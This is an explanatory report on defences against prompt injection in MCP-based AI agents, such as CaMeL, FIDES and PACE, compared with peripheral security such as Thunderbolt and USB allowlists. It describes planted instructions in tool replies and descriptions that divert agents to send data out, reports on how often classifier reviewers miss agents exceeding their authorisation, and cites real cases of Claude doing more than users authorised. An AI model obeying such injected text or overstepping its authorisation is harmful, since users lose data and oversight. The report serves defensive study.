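1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program sets out which tools to call, in what order and with what data.
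2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable. The privileged model never sees the result.
3. If someone has to read free text, for example to find an address in a message, the program passes it to a quarantined model. That model has no tools and returns its answer in a fixed form.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and those records, and allows or refuses the call.

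For the weather request, the program gets the forecast and then emails it to Dana. The privileged model finishes writing the program before the weather server replies, so the sentence about invoices can't add a step, though it can end up in the body of Dana's email. If the program had taken the recipient's address from the weather server's reply, a policy could refuse to send the email.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues later ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and CaMeL completed only 49. In 22 cases the program didn't do what the user wanted, which a better model might have avoided. In at least 17 others, CaMeL's policies blocked a harmless task.

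### FIDES attaches labels to data

Microsoft's FIDES system (Costa et al.) lets the agent decide each step as it works. Every piece of data has a label that records whether it came from a trusted source and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result inherits the restrictions on all of its sources. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

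A basic agent with such labels soon becomes unable to act. Once it has read the weather server's reply, its whole context counts as untrusted, because there is no precise way to track which inputs influenced a language model's output. A policy that permits emails only from a trusted context then blocks the message to Dana.

FIDES avoids this by storing the untrusted reply in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model then calls the mail tool to send the variable's contents to Dana. Before the call runs, the policy checks that the decision to send and the choice of recipient came from a trusted context, and that the recipient is allowed to read the contents. The policy can allow the message body to be untrusted.

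Some requests depend on the hidden text, such as a request to email Dana only if it will rain. The model can then have a quarantined model read the forecast and answer only yes or no. A malicious server can make the answer wrong, but a single yes or no can't contain an instruction. The model can also open the variable and read all the text, but its context then becomes untrusted and it is no longer allowed to make sensitive calls.

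Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded against it. With the checks, a manual review of the scoring found that no attacks succeeded against either FIDES or the basic agent with labels. Averaged over the four environments, an unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, the basic agent with policies 42%, and FIDES with policies 50%. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES's lead over the basic agent doubled to 16 percentage points. So the policies provided the security guarantee, and the variables mainly helped the agent complete more tasks. These tests did not restrict answers to yes or no, so they don't measure the effect of that feature.

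The labels track data but not the choices an agent makes because of that data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee doesn't cover leaks through these choices, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge this. Suppose the user tells the agent to look up the weather in Oslo if a private email confirms a trip there. The weather server receives none of the email's contents, but its operator can infer the trip from the request. Blocking such leaks completely would mean forbidding almost any outside call after the agent had read something private, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

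### When the server writes the tool description

CaMeL and FIDES treat tool descriptions as trusted. Their planning models read the descriptions before any separation begins, so a weather server could put its sentence about invoices in its description. The assumption is reasonable for a company's own tools but not for an MCP server from an unknown author. To get CaMeL's protection against such a server, whoever runs the agent host also has to write or review the server's descriptions.

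CaMeL needs more detailed tool descriptions than an ordinary agent does. Its planner must know the exact format of a tool's output, because it writes the code that handles the output before seeing any. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add the format to every tool in both benchmarks they used. MCP has an optional schema for specifying the output format, which a host can read without relying on prose.

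*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewing a tool before approving it can't always settle whether it is safe. For example, two mail tools could have identical code that sends whatever text the model supplies, while one description tells the model to use a fixed template and the other tells it to copy in a password. A reviewer can't distinguish the tools by their code and can't rely on the descriptions, because *PACE* assumes the attacker may have written them.

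Their system, PACE, therefore checks each call just before it runs. It first freezes the arguments, so that nothing can change them during the check, and traces where they came from. It then works out what the call would do, such as send a message to a certain address, and compares those effects with permissions derived only from the user's request. Text from a model or a tool can't extend these permissions. The user in the example authorised an email to Dana, so an email to anyone else fails the check, whatever the weather server's description contains.

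Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three families of models. It had the lowest attack rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. An agent's task completion rate was at most three percentage points lower with PACE than with no defense. A small search for attacks designed to beat PACE failed on all 30 targets.

That is the smallest loss of useful work among these designs, but the guarantee is weaker. The researchers proved their security results for a strict version of PACE but ran all the experiments on a more lenient one, which can restore a call it first proposed to block. PACE can also miss a secret that a model has paraphrased, though it recognises one re-encoded in a standard way.

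### When one agent's data becomes another's instruction

The obvious way to imitate separate IOMMU tables is to give each tool its own agent with its own context. For example, one agent handles the weather, another handles mail, and a third, the orchestrator, passes work between them. This is easy to build because agents can act as MCP servers for one another.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in October 2026 that isolation can fail even when every agent runs CaMeL. In their test, a user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The orchestrator's planner never received the records, as CaMeL requires. But its program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent's planner read the planted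 instruction and planned an extra email to an outside address.

The repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions that the next agent's planner may read, and the other carries values, of which the planner sees only the names. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and values keep their labels as they move between agents.

The researchers ran 949 attacks per model on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, success rates varied widely between models, from 36.1% against GPT-4.1 to 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and zero against GPT-5.5.

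On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents, using CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models tested, the losses were 13.4 points and less than one. Most of the loss therefore comes from planning ahead, and it appears to shrink as models improve.

### Checking programs before they run

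CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, checks a CaMeL program before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take and marks which values come from untrusted sources. It then uses a model checker, a program that tests all the paths, to look for a violation of the rules. If the model checker finds one, CaMeLoT sends the planner a description of the path that breaks the rules, and the planner rewrites the program.

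Suppose the planner's program finds Bob's address in a chat channel and sends a message to that address. CaMeLoT rejects the program before it runs because anyone in the channel could have supplied a false address. CaMeL would stop the same call only when the program reached it, after earlier steps had taken effect. CaMeLoT fully covered 22 of 28 security policies from CaMeL's AgentDojo tests. Most of the others depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can read a file.

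CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of actions, such as requiring someone's approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. In a test with seven unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often anyone would need it.

Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, also checks programs before they run but doesn't require the whole plan at the start. The developer uses the type system of the programming language Haskell to define which actions a task may include. The model writes a program, and the type checker rejects it if it contains any other action. An accepted program can fetch some data and hand it to another model, which writes the next program under the same or stricter rules. When a model reads untrusted data, its privileges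 drop to those of the data's source.

ELBA completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies on. All four models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted all 105 standard attacks even without policies, so those attacks can no longer show whether a defence works. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by replacing a model's task with the planted instruction whenever it received one.

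Without policies, between 16% and 42% of these forced attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded. This result is better evidence than a low success rate for known attacks, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack. However, the models completed fewer of the users' tasks with policies (40% to 48%) than without them (67% to 76%).

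### Gateways and the coverage of existing defences

CaMeL and its successors require changes to the agent. A company can more easily install a gateway, a program that relays messages between its agent hosts and MCP servers. The gateway can apply one set of rules to all the company's agents, hide or block tools, and keep a log.

The July 2026 specification makes this easier for remote servers. Each request must name its method and tool in the headers, which a gateway can read without opening the body of the request. Servers must reject requests whose headers and body don't match, so an agent can't label a request to send mail as a search. But the gateway still has to open the body to check an email's recipient. It normally doesn't receive what the user asked for or the rest of the context, so it can block all mail to outside addresses but can't determine whether the user or the weather server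 prompted a particular email.

Some gateways also look for malicious text. MCP-Guard first searches messages for known patterns, then runs a trained classifier, and refers uncertain cases to a language model. The fast first stage handles obvious attacks, so the slower stages have fewer messages to check. Text filters become less effective when an attacker adapts. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks against a given defence, raised the attack success rate against the filter PIGuard from 6.6% to 14.8% with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

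*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compared 49 kinds of attack on MCP with 13 existing defences, including scanners, gateways and runtime monitors. It counted an attack as covered if a defence was in a position to detect, block or limit it. It did not measure whether the defence would succeed, so the results are an upper limit on protection.

Eleven of the 13 defences covered tool poisoning, but none covered control-flow hijacking, in which planted instructions or misleading results divert an agent to a different sequence of tool calls. The weather server's attack on the mail tool is an example. CaMeL and FIDES, which address this attack, were not among the 13, so the gap is more in the products and tools people can readily install than in the research. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also found that only one defence, a gateway from Lasso Security, covered an attacker who intercepts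 messages between client and server.

The percentages in the study's summary are less reliable than these broad findings because they don't match its detailed results. For example, the summary lists ToolHive, which manages MCP servers, as covering every supply-chain attack, but the detailed results don't list it as covering tool poisoning, which is one of those attacks.

### The cost in flexibility

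People use agents for tasks they can't fully specify in advance. An agent buying something online may learn only at checkout that it has to log in, and only after logging in that the shop has emailed it a code. If it must write its whole plan first, or ignore every instruction on the page, it can't finish the purchase.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built a benchmark of 60 such tasks, each with at least one helpful instruction in outside data. With GPT-4o as the agent, they obtained these results:

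| Defence | Approach | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard2 | Text filter | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Text filter | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | Hides tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then allows checked changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixed plan | 0% | 0% |

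CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, completed 55% of tasks, but 9% of attacks succeeded. That attack success rate would be too high for an agent that can make payments.

AgentDyn overstates the problem for ordinary use, because all its tasks are designed to depend on information that appears while the agent is working. AgentDyn counts only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. Real work presumably falls somewhere between the two. The main comparison also used models that were old by 2026, because newer ones had probably been trained on the standard attacks.

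Newer evidence still shows that agents complete far fewer tasks with fixed plans. In November 2026, *The Devil is in the Context* reported tests on newly generated cases with a recent model. Attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases without a defence, 7.5% with the filter PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. The agent completed 90% of tasks with PromptArmor and 27.5% with CaMeL. Every attack rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests only about 40 cases, so the difference in attacks between the two defences might come down to two cases. The difference in completed tasks is too large to come down to a few cases.

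A planner can partly make up for not seeing the data by preparing for more possibilities, but only if it can anticipate what might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Other defences may offer a better compromise between security and usefulness. *AutoDojo* reran several defences on AgentDyn's tasks and found that one, ROPE, resisted attacks without a large loss of useful work.

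Separation limits the damage when an attack succeeds, so it is worth some loss of flexibility even for users of the strongest models. Those models now resist nearly all published attacks without help, but attackers can write new ones. Zhou and colleagues note that OpenAI's automated attack system, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences, although GPT-5.5 had a perfect score in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests.

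For some requests, though, separation conflicts with usefulness. Several AgentDojo banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to pay a bill. FIDES blocks most of these by design, because the payment would depend on untrusted text. No label can resolve this, since the user wants the file's author to influence the payment. The user could name the payee and a maximum amount in the request, which would let a policy check the bill against them.

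An agent host also doesn't have to treat all tools alike. Linux applies its slower memory protections only to external devices. A host could similarly hide only the replies of servers it has no reason to trust, and apply strict policies only to tools that send data out, spend money or delete things. An agent comparing forecasts from three weather servers could then read them freely, as long as it had no access to the mail tool while doing so.

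## Asking the user for permission

An agent's user, unlike a gateway, knows whether an email should be sent, so many agent hosts ask before they act, just as Windows asked before it gave a new Thunderbolt dock access to memory. Such a prompt protects the user only under four conditions:

1. The user sees the true request. For an email, this means the actual recipient and text, displayed by software that the requester doesn't control.
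2. The user understands what approval would allow.
3. The user can refuse at a bearable cost. If refusing means giving up the afternoon's work, most people will approve.
4. The requester can't answer for the user.

Conficker's menu entry disguised a request to run the worm as an offer to open a folder. In early versions of Claude Code, a project's program could start before the user had answered the request for permission.

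### The Thunderbolt prompt

When someone plugged in a new Thunderbolt device, Windows displayed the device's name and offered to block its PCI Express connection, allow it once, or allow it permanently. Watson and his colleagues examined this prompt for the Thunderclap study. The name could be so vague that the user learned nothing from it. The name also did not describe the PCI Express hardware behind the Thunderbolt connection, so a dock with a malicious network card inside produced the same prompt as an ordinary dock.

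The Windows prompt did not show what rights the device would get. At the time, an approved device could read and write all of the computer's memory, even if the user approved it only once. A user who refused a dock lost any functions that relied on PCI Express, and could not tell from the prompt whether that loss was worthwhile.

The researchers added that people become used to prompts and judge a device by its shape. A charger doesn't need to read memory, so a request for access from something that looks like one ought to be a warning, but only a user who knows what the prompt means would notice. On newer Windows computers, the IOMMU limits which memory an approved device can reach, so approving a malicious device does less damage.

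### The dropped-drive study

A computer usually shows no prompt for an ordinary USB stick, so the user's only decision is whether to plug it in. *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment on how people make that decision. In April 2015, the researchers dropped 297 sticks at 30 locations on the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign campus, including car parks, hallways and classrooms, in the morning and the afternoon.

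Some USB sticks had no label, and others had keys attached, a return address, the word "confidential" or a label promising exam solutions. The files on them looked like ordinary documents but were web pages. When a finder opened one on a computer connected to the internet, the page loaded an image from the researchers' server. The server recorded that the file had been opened, and no program had to run on the finder's computer.

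People picked up 290 of the sticks (98%) and opened files on 135 (45%). Tischer and colleagues therefore estimated that an attack of this kind would succeed with between 45% and 98% of sticks. The true rate is probably well below 98%, which would require everyone who took a stick to have plugged it in. The first stick was connected within six minutes, and the median time to connection was 6.9 hours.

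The labels meant to tempt people made little difference. Finders opened files on 50% of the USB sticks marked as confidential or as exam solutions, 53% of those attached to keys and 45% of those without a label. The rate was only 29% for sticks with a return address, perhaps because finders could return them without looking inside. However, that difference could be due to chance.

Among people who found the USB sticks and agreed to take a survey, 68% said they had wanted to find the owner and 18% said they were curious. But nearly half first opened a holiday photo, even though the sticks with personal files also contained a CV, which would normally have the owner's contact details.

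Most finders (68%) took no precautions. Ten scanned the stick with antivirus software, which would not have detected altered firmware, and five trusted their operating system or security software to protect them. Another five used a university computer or a personal one they were willing to risk. The finders knew no less about computer security than other people at the university, so unusually careless users don't explain the results, though people on a campus may be more trusting than people at a bank.

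The study didn't test a permission prompt, but it suggests that someone who has already decided to help a stranger will probably say yes to a general question about whether to trust the device. A specific message could work better, because the finder might notice that something was wrong if the computer requested permission to use the supposed memory stick as a keyboard.

### ChoiceJacking and the owner's consent

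More than a decade ago, researchers found that a malicious charger could take data from a phone plugged into it. In response, phone makers added a prompt so that the phone opened a data connection only after its owner agreed, and this protection worked for about ten years.

*ChoiceJacking* (Draschbacher, Maar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Graz University of Technology in Austria, showed that a charger can produce its own input while it sets up the connection, which phone makers had assumed was impossible. The test charger could supply the consent that was supposed to come from the phone's owner, and it then gained access to photos, documents and other files on every device tested. The devices, 11 according to Communications of the ACM, came from eight manufacturers, including the six with the largest market share. On two manufacturers' phones, the charger could extract files even while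 the phone was locked.

The prompt would have failed even if the owner had read it, understood it and been ready to refuse, because the phone couldn't distinguish the owner's input from the charger's.

Apple and Google now require owners to confirm a data connection with a password or a biometric check on iOS 18.4 and Android 15, according to Kaspersky's *Data theft during smartphone charging*. A charger that can imitate a tap on "Yes" still lacks the password. When the study appeared, all but one of the manufacturers had acknowledged the findings and were working on fixes.

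Requiring a password makes each approval more annoying, so phone makers also have to limit how often they ask. Apple allows a one-hour period so that people who often connect accessories don't have to enter their passcode every time. If a device hasn't had a data connection with an accessory for more than three days, it blocks new data connections as soon as it locks.

An agent host can make a fix equivalent to Apple's and Google's by accepting approval only through a channel that neither the agent nor its servers can write to. Claude Code broke this rule when it let a project's settings approve the servers that the project supplied.

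### What MCP requires

The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This isn't a formal requirement, because "must" is in lower case and the specification gives the word its formal force only in capitals. The overview also states that the protocol itself can't enforce its principles on consent.

The Model Context Protocol chapter on tools uses the formal terms, but only recommends the same protections. Agent hosts should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show clearly when a tool runs, and display a tool's inputs before the call so that the user can notice data leaving. Developers decide how to design the interaction. A host that runs every tool without asking would ignore strong advice but could still comply with the protocol.

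Displaying the inputs is the most useful of these recommendations. Invariant Labs' attack on Cursor worked partly because the editor didn't show the user the full argument. The tool's title is a poor substitute because the server's author writes it, much as a Thunderbolt device supplied its own name. A host can better inform the user by showing the complete arguments and the server's address from the host's settings.

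The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is stricter about installation. Its *Security Best Practices* requires a host with one-click installation to show the full launch command, identify it as potentially dangerous, and let the user cancel.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) also sets binding rules for elicitation, in which a server requests information from the user during a tool call. The client must show which server is making the request and offer clear ways to decline or cancel. It must let users review and change their form entries before it sends them. If the server requests that the user open a web page, the client must first display the site's domain and get the user's consent.

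Servers are not allowed to use these forms to ask for passwords or payment details. A malicious server can ignore that rule, so users are better protected by seeing which server is asking. The server also writes the question and can supply default answers, which clients should pre-fill, so a user who submits the form without changing them gives the answers the server chose.

### Servers may ask only during a call

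Since July 2026, a Model Context Protocol server may ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from the client. Earlier versions of the protocol recommended this but did not require it. According to the protocol's post on the release candidate, every question now traces back to something that users "(or their agent) started".

Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*, the proposal behind the rule, argues that people can decide better when they know what the requested information is for. A user who asks about the weather can see why the weather server then requests a city, but would have no context for the same request an hour later.

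The rule probably changed little in practice. The proposal reports that a search of public code on GitHub found only one project that didn't follow it, a contrived example belonging to the proposal's own author. The rule also doesn't restrict what a server asks. An agent may have called the server without the user noticing, so a question tied to a call can still seem unprompted.

### What trust dialogs told developers

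Coding agents usually ask whether the user trusts a project folder before they work in it. In May 2026, *TrustFall*, by the security company Adversa AI, compared the wording of these dialogs in four command-line tools.

Before version 2.1, Claude Code warned that a project's MCP file could execute code. Users could trust everything, trust the folder with MCP disabled, or refuse. In the version that Adversa AI tested in May, the prompt instead read, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" The prompt also stated that Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", but did not mention MCP or name the servers that would start.

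The new wording gave users less of the information they needed to decide. "Here" suggests that the effects stay inside the folder, but a local MCP server can normally reach any file that the user can. Removing the middle option also made refusal less appealing, because a developer who wanted Claude's help reading the code but did not want to run its servers could no longer choose that in the dialog.

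The dialog in Google's Gemini CLI gave the most information, warning about a project's MCP servers and listing them by name. Cursor's command-line tool warned about MCP but didn't list the servers, and GitHub's Copilot CLI showed only a general question about trust. All four dialogs preselected approval, so a user could accept by pressing Enter.

Anthropic told Adversa AI that a user who accepts the dialog consents to the project's full configuration. That is a workable rule for deciding who is responsible, and more people may read a shorter question. But users can't meaningfully consent to programs they haven't been told about. A host can name the servers without asking additional questions, as Gemini CLI's dialog does.

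### How often users approve

Until recently, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each file write and shell command (Help Net Security, *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%.

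A high approval rate does not show that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all of them were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts were probably for routine commands, but points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. This suggests that people read plans more closely than commands. However, they may have rejected many plans for being poor solutions, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that they would notice an attack.

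Many users had also stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence of inattention. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

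The testers had no data or reputation of their own at risk, so developers working on their own projects might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less. Even so, a detection rate this low for clearly dangerous commands is hard to dismiss, and one would expect the decline over a session if people tire of answering.

### How small risks accumulate

Even a fairly attentive user can't rely on prompts for long. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times in a few weeks, and five of the requests are harmful. Also suppose the user has a 90% chance of catching each harmful request, independent of the others, which is a far higher rate than the testers achieved.

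The chance of catching all five harmful requests is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one gets through. After 10,000 prompts with 50 harmful requests, that chance rises to 99.5%.

Asking the user less often helps if the host can safely settle most of the harmless requests itself and the user then pays more attention to the rest. If the host asked about only 50 requests, including all five harmful ones, and the user's chance of missing each harmful one fell from 10% to 2%, the chance that at least one got through would fall from 41% to about 10%. But the user can't catch a harmful request that the host wrongly allows without asking.

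### What replaced some of the prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks many of Claude Code's actions. As described at launch, Claude Code could read files and edit the current project without this check, since developers can review and undo edits through version control. The second model checked most other actions, including shell commands and calls to external tools.

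The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results, which could contain injected instructions, or the agent's own explanations, which could lead it to approve something dangerous. A quick check stops anything that looks suspicious, and a slower one then reconsiders those cases. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, so a refusal usually adds one more attempt instead of ending the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

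Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans on August 14, 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans.

Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 commands used in the experiment with paid testers, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have raised the total only to 943 and missed the other 110.

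Auto mode is less reliable at catching an agent that exceeds its authorisation while trying to help. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than a user authorised, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In return, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

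In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to clean up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. If asked, the user could settle this with one answer, but the classifier has to infer it from earlier messages.

Results from real use also favour auto mode, but less conclusively. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

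In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so the results show little about how much protection auto mode added. Automatic review had a clearer effect in OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own reviewer. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that reviewer.

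### When a prompt helps

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A permission prompt has the best chance of working for these decisions, because they are rare enough to get the user's attention and a mistake is hard to undo. The prompt also needs to describe the specific action, as in "Delete the customer table in the live database?" rather than "Allow this tool to run?", so that the user has enough information to object.

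When the July version of MCP came out, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase gave two suitable examples: Supabase's tools will be able to request confirmation of a new project's cost before creating it, and of a query that would delete data before running it. The server sends these requests, so they protect users from an agent's mistake but not from a malicious server, which could omit them. To protect users from a malicious server, the agent host has to request permission itself.

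When the user asks the agent to email the forecast to Dana, the host can allow that email without a prompt. If the agent then tries to send invoices to someone else, the host can hold the email and show the user the actual address and the list of attachments. The user can see that they didn't ask for this, and can refuse it without stopping the forecast from reaching Dana.

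## Approved lists and proof of identity

A company can spare its staff most permission prompts by using an allowlist, a list of permitted devices or tools, and having the computer refuse everything else. An attacker then only has to match whatever the list records about an approved entry, so the list's protection depends on which details it records.

| What the list records | Where the value comes from | What can change while the entry still matches |
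|---|---|---|
| Name or product number | The device, or whoever wrote the tool's entry | Everything else |
| Serial number | The device | Everything else |
| Port or web address | The host's own connection | The device in the port, or the program behind the address |
| Signature | The holder of a private key | The content, if the same holder signs again |
| Hash of the content | The host's own calculation | Anything outside the content that the host hashed |

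### Device rules in Windows and Linux

Microsoft's *Manage Device Installation with Group Policy* explains how administrators can allow or block devices by the identification strings that Windows uses to choose a driver. A rule can cover a single device, a make and model, a class such as printers, or all removable devices. Blocking rules normally override allowing ones, but administrators can choose to have the more specific rule take precedence. A company can then block USB storage in general but allow one model of USB stick.

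The device itself supplies the strings, including the vendor and product numbers, so another maker's device can send the same ones. *Defending against malicious peripherals with Cinch* (2015) says that USB devices report their identity and capabilities "without authentication" and that custom USB devices had become cheap to build. A device that poses as a keyboard, like the BadUSB stick, can therefore pose as the exact model a company has approved.

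Microsoft's guide lists two benefits of these rules: they make it harder for employees to copy company data onto their own sticks, and support staff only have to deal with models they know. The rules suit both purposes because an ordinary stick reports its real model, but they are much weaker against a device built to report a false one.

On Linux, the program USBGuard blocks any unlisted device until the user decides what to do with it. USBGuard's *Rule Language* lets a rule specify a device's vendor and product numbers, name, serial number or port. The program can also create a starting list from the devices already plugged in. If one of them has no serial number, USBGuard ties it to its current port. The computer can determine the port without relying on the device, and the real device occupies that port most of the time, so an attacker would usually have to unplug the approved device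 first.

USBGuard's most specific rules use a hash, a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes. According to Ubuntu's manual page, this hash covers the device's attributes and its USB descriptors. The device reports these details itself, and the hash doesn't cover its firmware, so a copy that reports the same details gets the same hash.

Other USBGuard rules restrict devices by the functions they declare, regardless of who made them. For example, a rule can permit a memory stick only if storage is the sole function it declares, which blocks a stick that also declares a keyboard. Another can permit a keyboard only if no other USB keyboard is already approved. This works well on a desktop, but many laptops have built-in keyboards that do not connect through USB, so a false keyboard could be the first one USBGuard detects.

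A host can identify a device correctly and still accept later data from a different one. In some setups, a malicious device can answer a request meant for an approved device, because neither the host nor the hubs in between check which device replied.

### Apple's Thunderbolt list

In the Thunderclap research, Watson and his colleagues had to get past an allowlist before they could attack a Mac's memory. They report that macOS loaded drivers for PCI Express devices connected through Thunderbolt only if a system file listed the devices as approved. The researchers made their fake network card report the vendor and product numbers of the card inside Apple's first Mac Pro, and macOS accepted it.

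Apple also had a list of approved Thunderbolt products, which relied on an identity stored in each product's Thunderbolt hardware. This identity did not cover the PCI Express card behind it. When the researchers replaced the card inside their dock, the Mac accepted the new one without any message. On Windows, replacing the card in an approved device did not bring back the permission prompt either. Apple's list even included enclosures for external graphics cards, which are designed to let owners insert a card of their choice.

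### Thunderspy and copied identities

Intel gave Thunderbolt a system for remembering approved devices. At the default level, the computer recognised a device by a unique identifier. At a stricter level, the computer also stored a secret key on the device and later tested the device with a challenge that only a holder of the key could answer. Both levels were supposed to deny unapproved devices any access to PCI Express. Ruytenberg's *When Lightning Strikes Thrice* lists the attacks this should have prevented, including one in which a device poses as another model to reach a vulnerable driver.

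*Breaking Thunderbolt Protocol Security* (Ruytenberg, 2020), known as Thunderspy, showed that both levels could fail. A device's names and numbers had no cryptographic link to its hardware or to one another. The Thunderbolt controller checked its firmware's signature during updates but not at startup, so someone who opened a device and rewrote its memory chip could give it the identity of an approved one. The secret key did not prevent this, because an attacker with access to the approved device could copy the key too.

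Ruytenberg also found that an attacker who opened the laptop's case could change its security level while the settings menu still showed the old one. These attacks require some skill and time alone with the computer, so they threaten a traveller who leaves a laptop in a hotel room much more than most people at home.

Intel's *More Information on Thunderbolt™ Security Research Published by Eindhoven University* (2020) replied that the major operating systems had added memory protection in 2019, and that the researchers had not shown a successful memory attack on a computer with that protection enabled. Ruytenberg's results for macOS support this. A device with a false identity got past Apple's approved list, but the IOMMU kept restricting its memory access, so it could do roughly what a malicious USB stick can.

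Intel's answer helped owners of older computers less, because the protection also needs firmware support. The Thunderspy website offers tools that aim to add it to capable machines sold between 2013 and 2020. According to the site, manufacturers could do the same with a firmware update. Where the IOMMU was active, it limited the damage even though the identity check had failed completely, which is a good reason to keep both.

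### Certificates for USB-C devices

A device sends its serial number to any host that asks, so an attacker can copy the number and impersonate the device. With public-key cryptography, a device can prove its identity without revealing anything an attacker could reuse. It keeps a private key in protected storage and has a certificate, signed by an authority the host trusts, that links the matching public key to the device's maker. The host sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the host checks the signature with the public key. The number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier answer fails the check.

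USB Type-C Authentication uses a certificate and a matching secret key to verify a device's identity. IEC (2018), the international standards body for electrical equipment, adopted the USB Implementers Forum's specification as a standard. USB-IF (2019) then launched a programme to issue certificates through the company DigiCert. The forum presented it as protection against substandard chargers and malicious firmware or hardware. A maker must have its own vendor number to get a certificate, according to USB-IF's page on the subject. Someone who copies a certified maker's vendor number still lacks the maker's secret key.

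The programme remains optional. USB-IF's licensing document requires an authentication test for use of the forum's charging logo only if the product supports authentication. A host therefore can't easily require certificates, because it would have to reject the many ordinary keyboards and USB sticks that have none. A company that buys all its own equipment could require them, but this would be impractical for most home users.

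A valid certificate also doesn't show that the device's firmware is unaltered. The signed answer includes a hash of the device's descriptors, which should reveal a memory stick that has started identifying itself as a keyboard too. But the firmware supplies those descriptors, so altered firmware can supply false ones and have them signed. To prevent this, the device has to verify its own firmware before running it.

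### Checking the firmware of a PCI Express device

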